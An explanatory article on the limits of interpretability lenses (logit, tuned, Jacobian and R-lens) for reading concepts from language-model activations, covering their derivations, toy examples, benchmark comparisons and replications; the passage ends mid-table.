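# Limits of Lens Methods for Reading Concepts Inside Language Models

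## How a lens turns an internal state into words

A language model is a program that takes a passage and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It writes by picking one piece, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. Each calculation involves many steps of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which mean nothing to a person who looks at them directly. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent.

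Lenses are a family of tools that convert a list of numbers from the middle of a language model's computation into a ranked list of words. Given the prompt "the animal that spins webs has", a model will probably mention eight legs. A lens applied partway through the computation can rank "spider" near the top, although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. How much anyone should conclude from such a list depends on how the lens produces it.

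### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) tried out the first lens on OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Newer vocabularies are larger. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 152,000 tokens for the Qwen2.5 models and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Even so, many words have no token of their own. For example, GPT-2 splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive".

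The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In the largest GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers in turn. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, and a lens takes activations as input.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a second block, which processes the information at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the existing vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far, and whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

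After the last layer, the model has to turn an activation of 1,600 numbers into a score for each of 50,257 tokens. It rescales the activation to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, usually written W_U, which has one row of 1,600 entries per token. To score a token, the model multiplies the token's row with the activation entry by entry and adds up the products (the inner product). A function called softmax then turns the scores, or logits, into probabilities that sum to one. Each row of W_U can therefore be treated as a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a token, and an activation that points in that direction gives the token a high score.

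### Concepts as directions

Lenses rely on a broader assumption, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised, that networks store features of the input as directions in activation space. On this view, an activation vector is the sum of the directions for all the concepts present in the passage, each multiplied by how strongly that concept is present.

The idea that a direction can represent a concept goes back to word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. Later work on language models found directions for sentiment and for the latitude and longitude of places, among other things. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) recounts that in several chat models, a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal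 on or off.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the idea that concepts are directions, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The word-vector result also depended on the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that "concepts are directions" can be tested only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset. The assumption is therefore reasonable for many concepts but wrong for some, and a lens's readout does not show which case applies.

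The other complication is that a space of 1,600 dimensions has at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary, let alone the concepts a model might need. Networks seem to get around this through superposition, storing more concepts than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and because any one passage involves only a few concepts. But the overlap also makes the activations harder to read, as the toy example below shows.

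### The logit lens

In the 2020 post, nostalgebraist started from the fact that a model already contains a dictionary between vectors and tokens. The model uses it to get from a vector back to tokens only once, after the last layer. The post did the same after every layer. Written as a formula, with h for the activation at some layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(h) )

The logit lens applies the model's own final step to an internal state from an earlier layer. It needs no training. It produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the readout is the list of tokens ranked by probability.

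On GPT-2, the readouts made sense surprisingly early. The first layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next gave shallow guesses of the right part of speech or register, and later layers gave better guesses. By the middle of the network, the model's eventual answer was often near the top. After the words "model with 175", for instance, an early top guess was "million". The correct word was "billion", and the model's final guess was a comma. More recently, *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, runs the logit lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt about the animal that spins webs. The lower layers it plots give fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

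It is not obvious that any of this should work, since W_U was only ever fitted to the output of the last layer. The reason lies in the additions. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set the argument out in two lines. Each layer computes

next h = h + F(h)

where F(h) is the layer's update. Applying this repeatedly, the final activation equals the activation at any earlier layer plus the sum of all the updates still to come. The logit lens sets that sum to zero. It answers a hypothetical question: what would the model output if every remaining layer added nothing? When the remaining updates are small the answer will be close to the real output, and near the end of the network they often are.

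Addition also encourages the model to use the same coordinates at every layer. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could in principle perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vector arbitrarily at every layer. The lens would then return gibberish, even though no information had been lost. Residual connections make this unlikely because the easiest thing for a layer to learn is to leave the vector unchanged. A common training penalty on large weights also makes it less likely, by favouring many small changes over a few big ones.

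These are tendencies, and in some models they are too weak for the logit lens to work well. Belrose and colleagues report poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and that OPT model, the top-ranked token at more than half the layers is often the most recent input token. The lens is also systematically biased toward some tokens. In one GPT-Neo model, the average readout at most layers differs from the average final output by 4 to 5 bits, on a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. On the same measure, a small Pythia model differs from one about 75 times its size by 0.0068 bits. One cause is that later updates do not average out to zero, so dropping them removes something the unembedding needs. Another is that the coordinates drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both insert a correction for each layer between h and W_U,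 but they compute it differently.

### A toy example with overlapping directions

Even a better correction would leave some error, because one source of error is the geometry of the token directions. For example, a model might have activations of only two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens: "red", with direction (1, 0), "Mars", with direction (0, 1), and "rust", with direction (0.6, 0.8). All three directions have length one. If the layers so far have written one part red and two parts Mars into the stream, the activation is (1, 2). Without normalisation, which here would change the size of the scores but not their order, the lens returns these scores:

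| Token | Calculation | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| rust | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 | 2.2 | 47% |
| Mars | 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 | 2.0 | 39% |
| red | 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 | 1.0 | 14% |

"Rust" ranks first although nobody added it to the state. Its direction lies between those of "red" and "Mars", so it picks up 0.6 from the red and 1.6 from the Mars. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits such a score into signal, which comes from the concept itself, and cross-talk, which comes from other concepts whose directions overlap with it. Here the score for "Mars" is all signal, while the score for "rust" is all cross-talk. "Rust" would also rank first with other amounts, as long as there is more than half as much Mars as red and less than three times as much.

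The point (1, 2) also equals five-thirds of rust plus two-thirds of Mars, with no red, so someone working backwards from the activation alone could not tell which combination produced it. Real models have the same problem because they also have more token directions than dimensions.

Overlap between directions can inflate scores without changing which concepts rank highest. Levine gives the example of five directions in a plane, spaced evenly like the points of a pentagon, with two neighbouring concepts each present in an amount of 1. Each of the two scores 1.31 instead of 1, but both still outrank the other three.

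The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, gives a minimum overlap that at least one pair of directions must reach. For 50,257 directions in 1,600 dimensions, this is about 0.025, compared with 0.6 and 0.8 in the toy example. The limited number of dimensions therefore forces very little overlap on any one pair. But a trained model doesn't necessarily spread its directions evenly, and *J-Space* notes that neighbouring words, word fragments and translations of the same word give a lens redundant or ambiguous entries.

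Small overlaps also add up when many concepts are present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study readers that score each concept by an inner product, as a lens does. For such a reader to be accurate on every combination of concepts, the activation's width must grow roughly with the square of the number of concepts present at once. A reader that instead searches for a small set of concepts that jointly account for the activation needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number. The paper also shows that the inner-product reader's errors come from overlap between the direction used to read one concept and the direction in which the model stores another. These directions coincide in the toy example, but in a real model the lens supplies the reading directions and training determines the storage directions, so the two may differ.

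### Lenses and probes

Before lenses, researchers usually looked for a concept in an activation with a probe, and they still use both methods. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept chosen in advance. To find out whether a model represents grammatical number, for instance, a researcher collects sentences with singular and plural subjects, labels them, records the activation at some position in each, and fits a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. For Levine's example, the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...", a working probe gives "plural" even though the nearest noun is singular.

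The choice of labels strongly affects a probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. When the researchers labelled each disc as black or white, the probes were 62 to 75% accurate. When they labelled the same discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model already contained this information, but the black and white labels did not match how it was represented.

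Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in the course chapter *Lenses*, say the main reason to use a lens is that it avoids the setup a probe needs. A probe requires a separate training run at each layer and a list of categories chosen beforehand, whereas the logit lens reuses the model's own prediction step. One pass scores the whole vocabulary, so a lens can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. However, a lens can output only tokens, while a probe can target anything that people can label, including properties with no one-word name. A probe's accuracy on fresh labelled examples also gives at least a rough idea of how often it is wrong, though probes have errors of their own. A lens's readout has no set of correct answers to check it against.

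### What a reading might mean

If a lens ranks "spider" first in its readout, someone reporting this could mean that the activation encodes the concept, that the model uses it, or that the model is disposed to output the word. People easily confuse these claims, but they need different evidence.

"Encoded" is the weakest claim in the grading that Shi and colleagues propose. It requires only that some method predicts the concept better with the activation than without it. "Used" is a causal claim that changing only the concept in the activation should change the model's behaviour to match. Lee and colleagues stress that a concept can be encoded without being used. One reason is that information stays in the residual stream until some layer cancels it, so an activation may well carry a fact that no remaining layer uses.

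The word "sayable" comes closest to describing what a lens computes. The logit lens scores the words that an activation would make the model output if the computation stopped there. The Jacobian lens estimates an activation's average effect on what the model outputs now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, calls the representations this lens finds "verbalizable" for that reason.

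An experiment in that paper shows the difference between a concept being encoded, used and sayable. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same short passage after asking it either to predict the next word, which takes some sensitivity to whether the passage is in the past tense, or to say when the events took place. When the model was asked about the time of the events, "past" appeared among the ten highest-ranked tokens at some positions in the passage. It never did when the model was asked to predict the next word, yet the model still continued in the correct tense. The model encoded and used the tense in both cases, but the tense was sayable only when the question called for the word.

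In the toy example, by contrast, "rust" would be the model's most likely next token if (1, 2) were the activation after the last layer, because the lens and the model's output step are the same calculation there. The readout would correctly show what the model was likely to say but misrepresent what the earlier layers had written. Each of the following cases tests a different limit of what a lens can show.

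## Three lenses compared on questions with an unspoken middle step

To name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, a model first has to work out that the planet is Mars. "Mars" is an intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and researchers know in advance that a good lens should find it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) tests three lenses on a prompt of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the top-ranked tokens by depth, where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last.

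| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 33 | noise | nothing meaningful | noise |
| about 38 to 58 | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | red | color |
| about 58 to 92 | Mars, then red | red | Mars, then red |
| last few layers | red | red | red |

The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both find Mars, at about the same depth. On this prompt, the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens only by giving "color" at depths where the logit lens gives fragments. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appears in some of its lists, but lower down.

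### Why the tuned lens skips Mars

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in 2023 to correct the logit lens's errors. For each layer, it adds a matrix A, which converts that layer's coordinates into those of the final layer, and a constant vector b, which stands in for the average of the updates that the logit lens leaves out:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens( A h + b )

The model's own weights stay fixed. Training begins with A as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so the lens starts out as the logit lens. Over 250 steps, each on about 262,000 tokens of text, training then adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities close to the ones the model produces after its last layer. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

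KL = sum over all tokens of p × log( p / q )

Here p is the model's final probability for a token and q is the lens's. The sum is zero only when p and q are equal for every token. It does not depend on which concepts the activation holds at the layer being read.

If the model ends up certain of "red", the KL divergence reduces to −log q(red). A lens that gives "red" a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits, while one that gives "Mars" 90% and "red" 5% has a loss of 4.3 bits. The second lens may well describe the model better halfway through the question, but training moves A and b away from it.

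A matrix and a constant cannot do everything the skipped layers do, but they can exploit correlations. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, and from then on gives the most likely token of that kind. Belrose and colleagues designed the lens to predict the model's output, and it does this very well, outperforming the logit lens in every family of models they tried. But predicting the output so well makes it a poor tool for finding the unspoken middle step, Mars.

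In the first third of the network, the tuned lens does even less than this. Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the tuned and logit lenses assign to the same token and found them nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. When they removed b, the two lenses gave almost the same readouts. The matrix A was therefore close to the identity, and the whole improvement in prediction came from b, which is the same vector for every prompt. It can improve predictions, for example by favouring tokens that are common in any text, but it adds no information about the particular passage. From layer 38 onwards, b can't be the full explanation, because "red" answers a particular question.

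### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also puts a matrix between h and the unembedding, but the matrix comes from measuring effects. Take the activation h at some layer and at position t, add a small vector δ to it, and let the model run its remaining layers. The final activation changes at position t and also at later positions, because attention carries information forward. If δ is small enough, the change at a position t' is proportional to δ:

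change in final activation at t' ≈ K δ

K is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final activation changes with the j-th number of h. For a model whose activations have 5,120 numbers, K has about 26 million entries.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that K over several layers is the product of the single-layer Jacobians. Each layer computes h + F(h), so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of F. If all those derivatives were zero, K would be the identity at t' = t, and applying it would give the logit lens. K therefore keeps a first-order approximation of the layer updates that the logit lens drops.

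K differs from passage to passage because the layers are nonlinear. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the use that this one prompt makes of the concept. They want only the disposition, so they average K over all positions t in a passage, over the present and later positions t' ≥ t, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like the model's training data:

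J = average of K over t, over t' ≥ t, and over passages

This gives one matrix J per layer. The last step is the model's usual unembedding:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm( J h ) )

Each row of W_U J is the J-lens vector for one token. The vector for "Mars" is the direction in which a small push to the activation would, on average across ordinary text, most increase the final score of "Mars" at the current position or a later one. If the activation has a large component in that direction, "Mars" ranks high, even if it is unlikely to be the next word in this passage.

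Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, yields one row of the Jacobian per backward pass, so each passage takes as many backward passes as the activation has entries. In practice nobody computes K separately for each pair of positions. The formula averages over later positions, but the published pseudocode sums over them. Summing gives every pair of positions equal weight, and normalisation removes the overall factor.

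*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), which Anthropic commissioned, explains why the Jacobian should find Mars when a trained linear map does not. The linear map estimates what the final layer will contain when an earlier layer represents a concept, so its estimate includes whatever the later layers usually compute from that concept. The Jacobian estimates which outputs would become more likely if the concept were very slightly stronger, and a change that small does not set off the further computation.

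Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear fit from an activation to the average of the later final activations, so Nanda's distinction would disappear for fits of that type. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues also found, in measurements on the model Qwen3-8B, that the approximation gets worse with distance from the final layer.

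A direct comparison favours Nanda's view. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a Jacobian lens and a linear regression on the same English text and applied both to the same activations of Qwen3.5-9B. The two methods ranked different tokens first on 49 to 92% of prompts, depending on the layer, and disagreed most at the earliest layer tested. The comparison does not show which method was right.

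### What the average removes

Averaging has a cost, because effects that differ between contexts can cancel. Ostrow and colleagues mention a passage with the rule "today is opposite day", which changes how a model has to process everything else. Imagine that one direction in the activation marks statements as reversed. In a passage about hot soup, adding one unit of this direction raises the score of "cold" by 1. In a passage about cold soup, the reversed answer is "hot", so the same addition changes the score of "cold" by −1. The average effect on "cold" is

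( 1 + (−1) ) / 2 = 0

and the average effect on "hot" is zero for the same reason. An activation could contain ten units of reversal and the lens would add nothing to either score, although reversal decides the answer in both passages. If the fitting text had three passages about hot soup for every one about cold soup, the average effect on "cold" would be 0.5, and the lens would present reversal as coldness.

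Ostrow and colleagues turn this into a formula. For any direction v of length one, the size of J v is the product of three numbers: the average size of the effect of pushing along v, how steady that effect stays over later positions, and how similar it is across contexts. In the soup example, if one counts only the score of "cold", the first number is 1 and the last is 0, so the product is 0. They measured all three numbers on held-out text in four open models, and the leading directions of J were larger and steadier on each than random directions. They also propose variants that weight later positions by a wave of a chosen frequency, to bring out effects that change from token to token.

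*How to track your tangent space* (2026) tested the exact Jacobian of the passage under study, instead of the average, on Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA models. It suggests that context-specific information probably hurts the exact Jacobians by adding noise. Averaging is therefore useful, but it can also leave a concept out of the readout when the concept's effect varies with context, even if the model has the concept.

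### Six sets of prompts

One prompt about Mars is weak evidence, so Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a 2026 post about a variant of the Jacobian lens, gives examples for five similar sets. The arithmetic example below comes from Nanda. The last column shows how far the Jacobian lens led the logit lens in the original comparison.

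| Set | Example | Concept to find | Lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars | modest |
| Association | a woman can't shop without strangers pointing and holding up phones | fame | modest |
| Multilingual | the opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small | substantial |
| Order of operations | (3 + 4) * 2 | seven | substantial |
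| Poetry | the first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog | substantial |
| Typo | "our favorite resturant" | restaurant | substantial |

For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues chose one token position to examine. They counted the concept as recovered at k if it was among the k highest-ranked tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the fraction of concepts recovered. Each lens's overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

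The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets and the tuned lens lowest. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to output the concept. The logit lens did well for a method that needs no fitting, and Gurnee and colleagues call it very useful in practice.

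These sets supply the correct answers that lens readouts normally lack, but the scoring is generous. The paper uses 25 evenly spaced layers, so at k = 10 a lens can list up to 250 different tokens per prompt, and it passes if the right one appears once. In a vocabulary the size of Qwen2.5's, 250 random tokens would include "Mars" only about once in 600 prompts. A list of words loosely related to planets and colours would do much better, and pass@k has no penalty for the other 249 entries. Someone who doesn't know the answer would have to choose among all 250. Pass@k therefore estimates how often a lens finds a concept that is there, not how often a word in the readout is a concept the model is using.

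The test probably also overstates how well lenses work in general. All its concepts are single tokens, so concepts that a lens cannot name never count against it. And because a hit at any layer is enough, the score doesn't show how early a lens finds a concept. Nanda notes that intermediate concepts probably remain in the late layers, where the logit lens is a good approximation, so the test may miss some of the Jacobian lens's practical advantage in earlier layers.

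### Predicting the next token

When Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on agreement with the model's own next-token probabilities, the order changed. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, as its training would suggest. The Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence from the output than even the logit lens. The researchers regard this as a feature because they did not build the lens to anticipate the output.

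*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of measure. The post fits Jacobian lenses to two small GPT-2 models and compares how highly they and the logit lens rank the token that the model goes on to predict. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens's median rank was in the 220s, one place away from the logit lens's. The implementation seems sound because it matched the logit lens exactly when J was set to the identity, and its gradients agreed with direct perturbations of the network. But the original paper also reports roughly the same advantage for the logit lens on this measure, and the post never tests for intermediate concepts.

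It also found that the Jacobian lens did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead. This result is harder to dismiss because predicting those tokens is closer to what the average over later positions should capture. GPT-2 is small and suits the logit lens, so the result may not carry over to larger models. Still, it suggests that "disposed to say later" should not be read as a prediction of the coming words.

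The post also reports that setting all but the largest 1% of the entries of J to zero made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But the winning lists consisted of filler such as commas and spaces, with only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts. Common tokens are often the right prediction, so a lens can score well on this measure while revealing nothing about the prompt.

### Do later tokens explain the gain?

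Gurnee and colleagues varied most of the small decisions involved in building a Jacobian lens. They measured effects on the last layer or the one before it, held attention patterns fixed, counted only the current position or only later ones, and replaced means with medians. They describe the results as fairly consistent. Measuring at the second-to-last layer with plain means recovered slightly more concepts. With only 10 passages, the lens outperformed both other lenses.

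Nanda draws a stronger conclusion from the same tests. Versions of the Jacobian lens that count only the present position do only mildly better than the logit lens, so Nanda attributes the rest of the gain to counting later tokens. In the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear soon after, so only a lens that counts later positions picks it up. The two accounts are compatible, because a small difference among versions of the Jacobian lens can still make up most of its lead if the logit lens is close behind.

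Yan and colleagues ran a more direct test on Qwen3-8B with the same six tasks. They built one lens from present positions only and another from later positions only. For each prompt, they counted the layer and position pairs where an intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens.

| Set | All positions | Present only | Later only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 16.6 | 13.3 | 16.8 |
| Association | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
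| Multilingual | 40.1 | 33.6 | 30.4 |
| Order of operations | 12.8 | 12.8 | 6.2 |
| Poetry | 19.5 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| Typo | 14.4 | 16.1 | 10.8 |

The results support Nanda's reading on questions like the one about Mars. Removing later positions lowers the count by a fifth, while removing the present position does not lower it. In arithmetic, by contrast, the present position alone does as well as the full lens, and later positions alone do half as well. For typos, later positions even seem to make the results worse. Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens, so their results can't show how much of the lead over it comes from later tokens, but they make a single explanation for all six sets unlikely.

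They also found that the choice of which position pairs to average does make a difference. A small share of pairs accounts for most of the total effect, and averaging only the strongest 20% raised the count on five of the six sets, from 40.1 to 48.4 on the multilingual one. The count fell slightly on multihop questions. On GPT-2, leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank for the predicted token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens. The original paper's view that such choices matter little may be right for large models and its own measure, but it doesn't hold everywhere.

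### Lenses fitted on different text

The Jacobian lens also depends on which passages it is averaged over. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the kind of text and found no meaningful improvement. A study by He and colleagues instead tested whether the readout changes. They fitted separate Jacobian lenses on 100 English and 100 Chinese web texts, then applied both to the same activations from 80 prompts. On Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Control pairs, fitted on different texts in the same language, differed on only 1 to 10%.

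For example, a Chinese prompt asked Qwen3.5-9B for the capital of the UK. At layer 26, the English-fitted lens put "London" first and the Chinese-fitted lens put "伦敦", the Chinese name for London. This is expected because J is an average over the texts used to fit the lens. In English text, a push towards the concept of London makes the model more likely to write "London", while in Chinese text the same push makes "伦敦" more likely.

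On 39 of the 80 prompts for the Qwen model, the English-fitted lens gave mostly Latin script and the Chinese-fitted lens mostly Chinese. The language of a readout therefore doesn't establish the language of the computation. This weakens a claim in the original paper, which takes English words in the readout of a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model does its intermediate processing in English. The fitting language could also distort pass@k. A lens that ranks the Chinese word for Mars first has arguably found the concept, but a test that looks only for "Mars" would count it as a miss.

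He and colleagues developed the Sparse Readout Prism to find out whether two different tokens reflect the same underlying content. The method trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites vectors as sums of a few learned directions called features, on the unembedding matrix, whose rows are the token directions. Each token's direction then becomes a short sum of features plus a remainder. Because a token's score is an inner product with its direction, the score splits into one contribution from each feature and one from the remainder. On a prompt about a programmer who reproduced a crash and "filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The features contribute 20.43 points to this gap and the remainder contributes −0.06. The leading features concern software defects.

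When the researchers compared the two lenses' autoencoder features, "London" and "伦敦" shared their largest feature. Across all cases where the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top token, the largest feature was the same in 44% on the Qwen model and about 60% on Ministral, so many disagreements are differences of wording. But agreement was weakest at the earliest layer in every comparison across languages. At layer 21 of the Qwen model, the lenses disagreed on 80% of all prompts and shared their largest feature on only 26%, so translation explains only part of the disagreement there. The features also depend on how the researchers trained the autoencoder, which makes a shared feature evidence of related content but not proof.

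### Replication and cost

Nanda replicated the method with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model that is smaller and weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 25 passages of 128 tokens, measured effects at the second-to-last layer, and skipped the first four tokens of each passage because their activations were unusually large. They had to write new test prompts. The results replicated on multilingual and typo prompts. Scores on the association prompts looked poor, but Nanda counts that set as a success because related words ranked high and the test accepted only one answer per prompt. The results did not replicate on poetry and arithmetic prompts, which Nanda thinks may reflect experimenter error or the weaker model.

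In the multihop test, the direction for the final answer worked better in interventions than the direction for the middle step, which undercut a result that had looked weakly positive at first. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, which the model may relate by a simple shift in direction. In the Mars case, too, if a model can get from the question to "red" without a separate step through Mars, failing to find Mars isn't a fault of the lens.

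Fitting a lens takes one backward pass per passage for each number in the activation vector. Qwen 3.6 27B has activations of 5,120 numbers, so 25 passages take 128,000 backward passes, and the original recipe of 1,000 passages would take about 5 million. He and colleagues needed about 11 hours on one Nvidia A40 processor to fit a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 passages, and they estimate 110 hours for 1,000. Nanda's group also fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B, using four passages and about an hour on eight H200 processors. Its scores seemed reasonable, though the group did not check them closely. A coding agent given the paper did most of the replication well. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers ready-made lenses for eight open models with 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters.

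### A cheaper tuned lens and a cleaner Jacobian lens

Researchers have since extended both approaches. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniLens, a successor to the tuned lens for very large models. A full matrix A has d × d entries for activations of length d. OmniLens writes A as the identity plus the product of two narrow matrices, which takes only 2 × d × r entries, where r is usually 64. For d = 4,096, that is about 3% as many. OmniLens also calculates the KL divergence on a selection of tokens instead of the entire vocabulary. These two savings allowed the team to train 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, covering the outputs of single attention and processing blocks as well as the residual stream.

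OmniLens's training objective is still the model's final output, so there is no reason to expect it to stop skipping Mars. Pettyjohn and colleagues acknowledge the difference and describe the two kinds of lens as complementary. A lens that tracks the output can still help with multi-step questions. When a model fails to recall the middle step, researchers can add it to the residual stream, and the lens can help them choose the layer. On the 70B model, the layer OmniLens selected achieved 82% of the largest possible gain, compared with 66% for the final layer.

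The R-lens changes the Jacobian lens instead. Its developers suspected that errors accumulate as backpropagation works its way down from the last layer, which would explain why early readouts are so noisy. They left the model's forward computation alone and changed three rules in the backward pass:

- In normalisation steps, the R-lens treats the scaling factor as a constant.
- In nonlinear functions inside the processing blocks, it treats the nonlinear part as a fixed multiplier.
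- Where a block multiplies two branches together, it assigns half the effect to each, because the ordinary derivative counts the product twice.

The R-lens is less noisy than the Jacobian lens, but its matrix no longer has an exact meaning as the true average derivative. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that the R-lens also doesn't add any new vocabulary.

On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens gives "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first does so at layer 14. On one about Michael Jordan, the R-lens first gives "basketball" at layer 4 and the Jacobian lens at layer 20. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports better scores for the R-lens on every model tested except the smallest of each type, with the largest gain on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). The score is pass@10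 at each layer, averaged over layers, so a lens scores higher if it finds a concept early. Most of these concepts eventually appear in the Jacobian lens's readout, so a test that accepts a hit at any layer, like the original one, would show much less of the improvement.

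## Choosing how many concepts a state may contain

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so its readout has no natural cutoff. If "Mars" comes third and "orbit" thirtieth, the list doesn't show whether the activation contains both concepts or only the first. Counting concepts also requires breaking the activation down into a definite set of components. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found about 25 J-lens vectors active at a typical moment. The meaning of that number depends on the limit they placed on the breakdown and the procedure they used.

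### The J-space

Writing an activation as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors is no evidence that the concepts in the sum are present. Each layer has more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and together they typically span the entire space, so any activation, even random noise, equals infinitely many different weighted sums of them.

Gurnee and colleagues add two restrictions. No amount may be negative, and at most k vectors may appear:

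h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

The number k is the sparsity level, and the J-space is the set of all points that a nonnegative sum of k token directions can match exactly. Nonnegative sums of two directions fill the wedge between them, and sums of k directions fill a k-dimensional cone with its tip at zero. Each choice of k tokens gives a different cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. It isn't a subspace, because adding points from two different cones can give a point that needs as many as 2k vectors.

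Most activations lie outside the J-space. The point in the J-space nearest to an activation is its J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. The amounts a₁ to aₖ serve as an inventory of the concepts present.

### An example with three vectors

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens: "dog", with v₁ = (1, 0), "cat", with v₂ = (0, 1), and "pet", with v₃ = (1, 1)/√2, which points halfway between v₁ and v₂. The activation is (1, 0.8), and its squared length is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64.

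| k | Vectors in the sum | Amounts | Share of squared length explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.8 | 39.0% |
| 1 | dog | 1 | 61.0% |
| 1 | pet | 1.27 | 98.8% |
| 2 | dog and cat | 1 and 0.8 | 100% |
| 2 | dog and pet | 0.2 and 1.13 | 100% |

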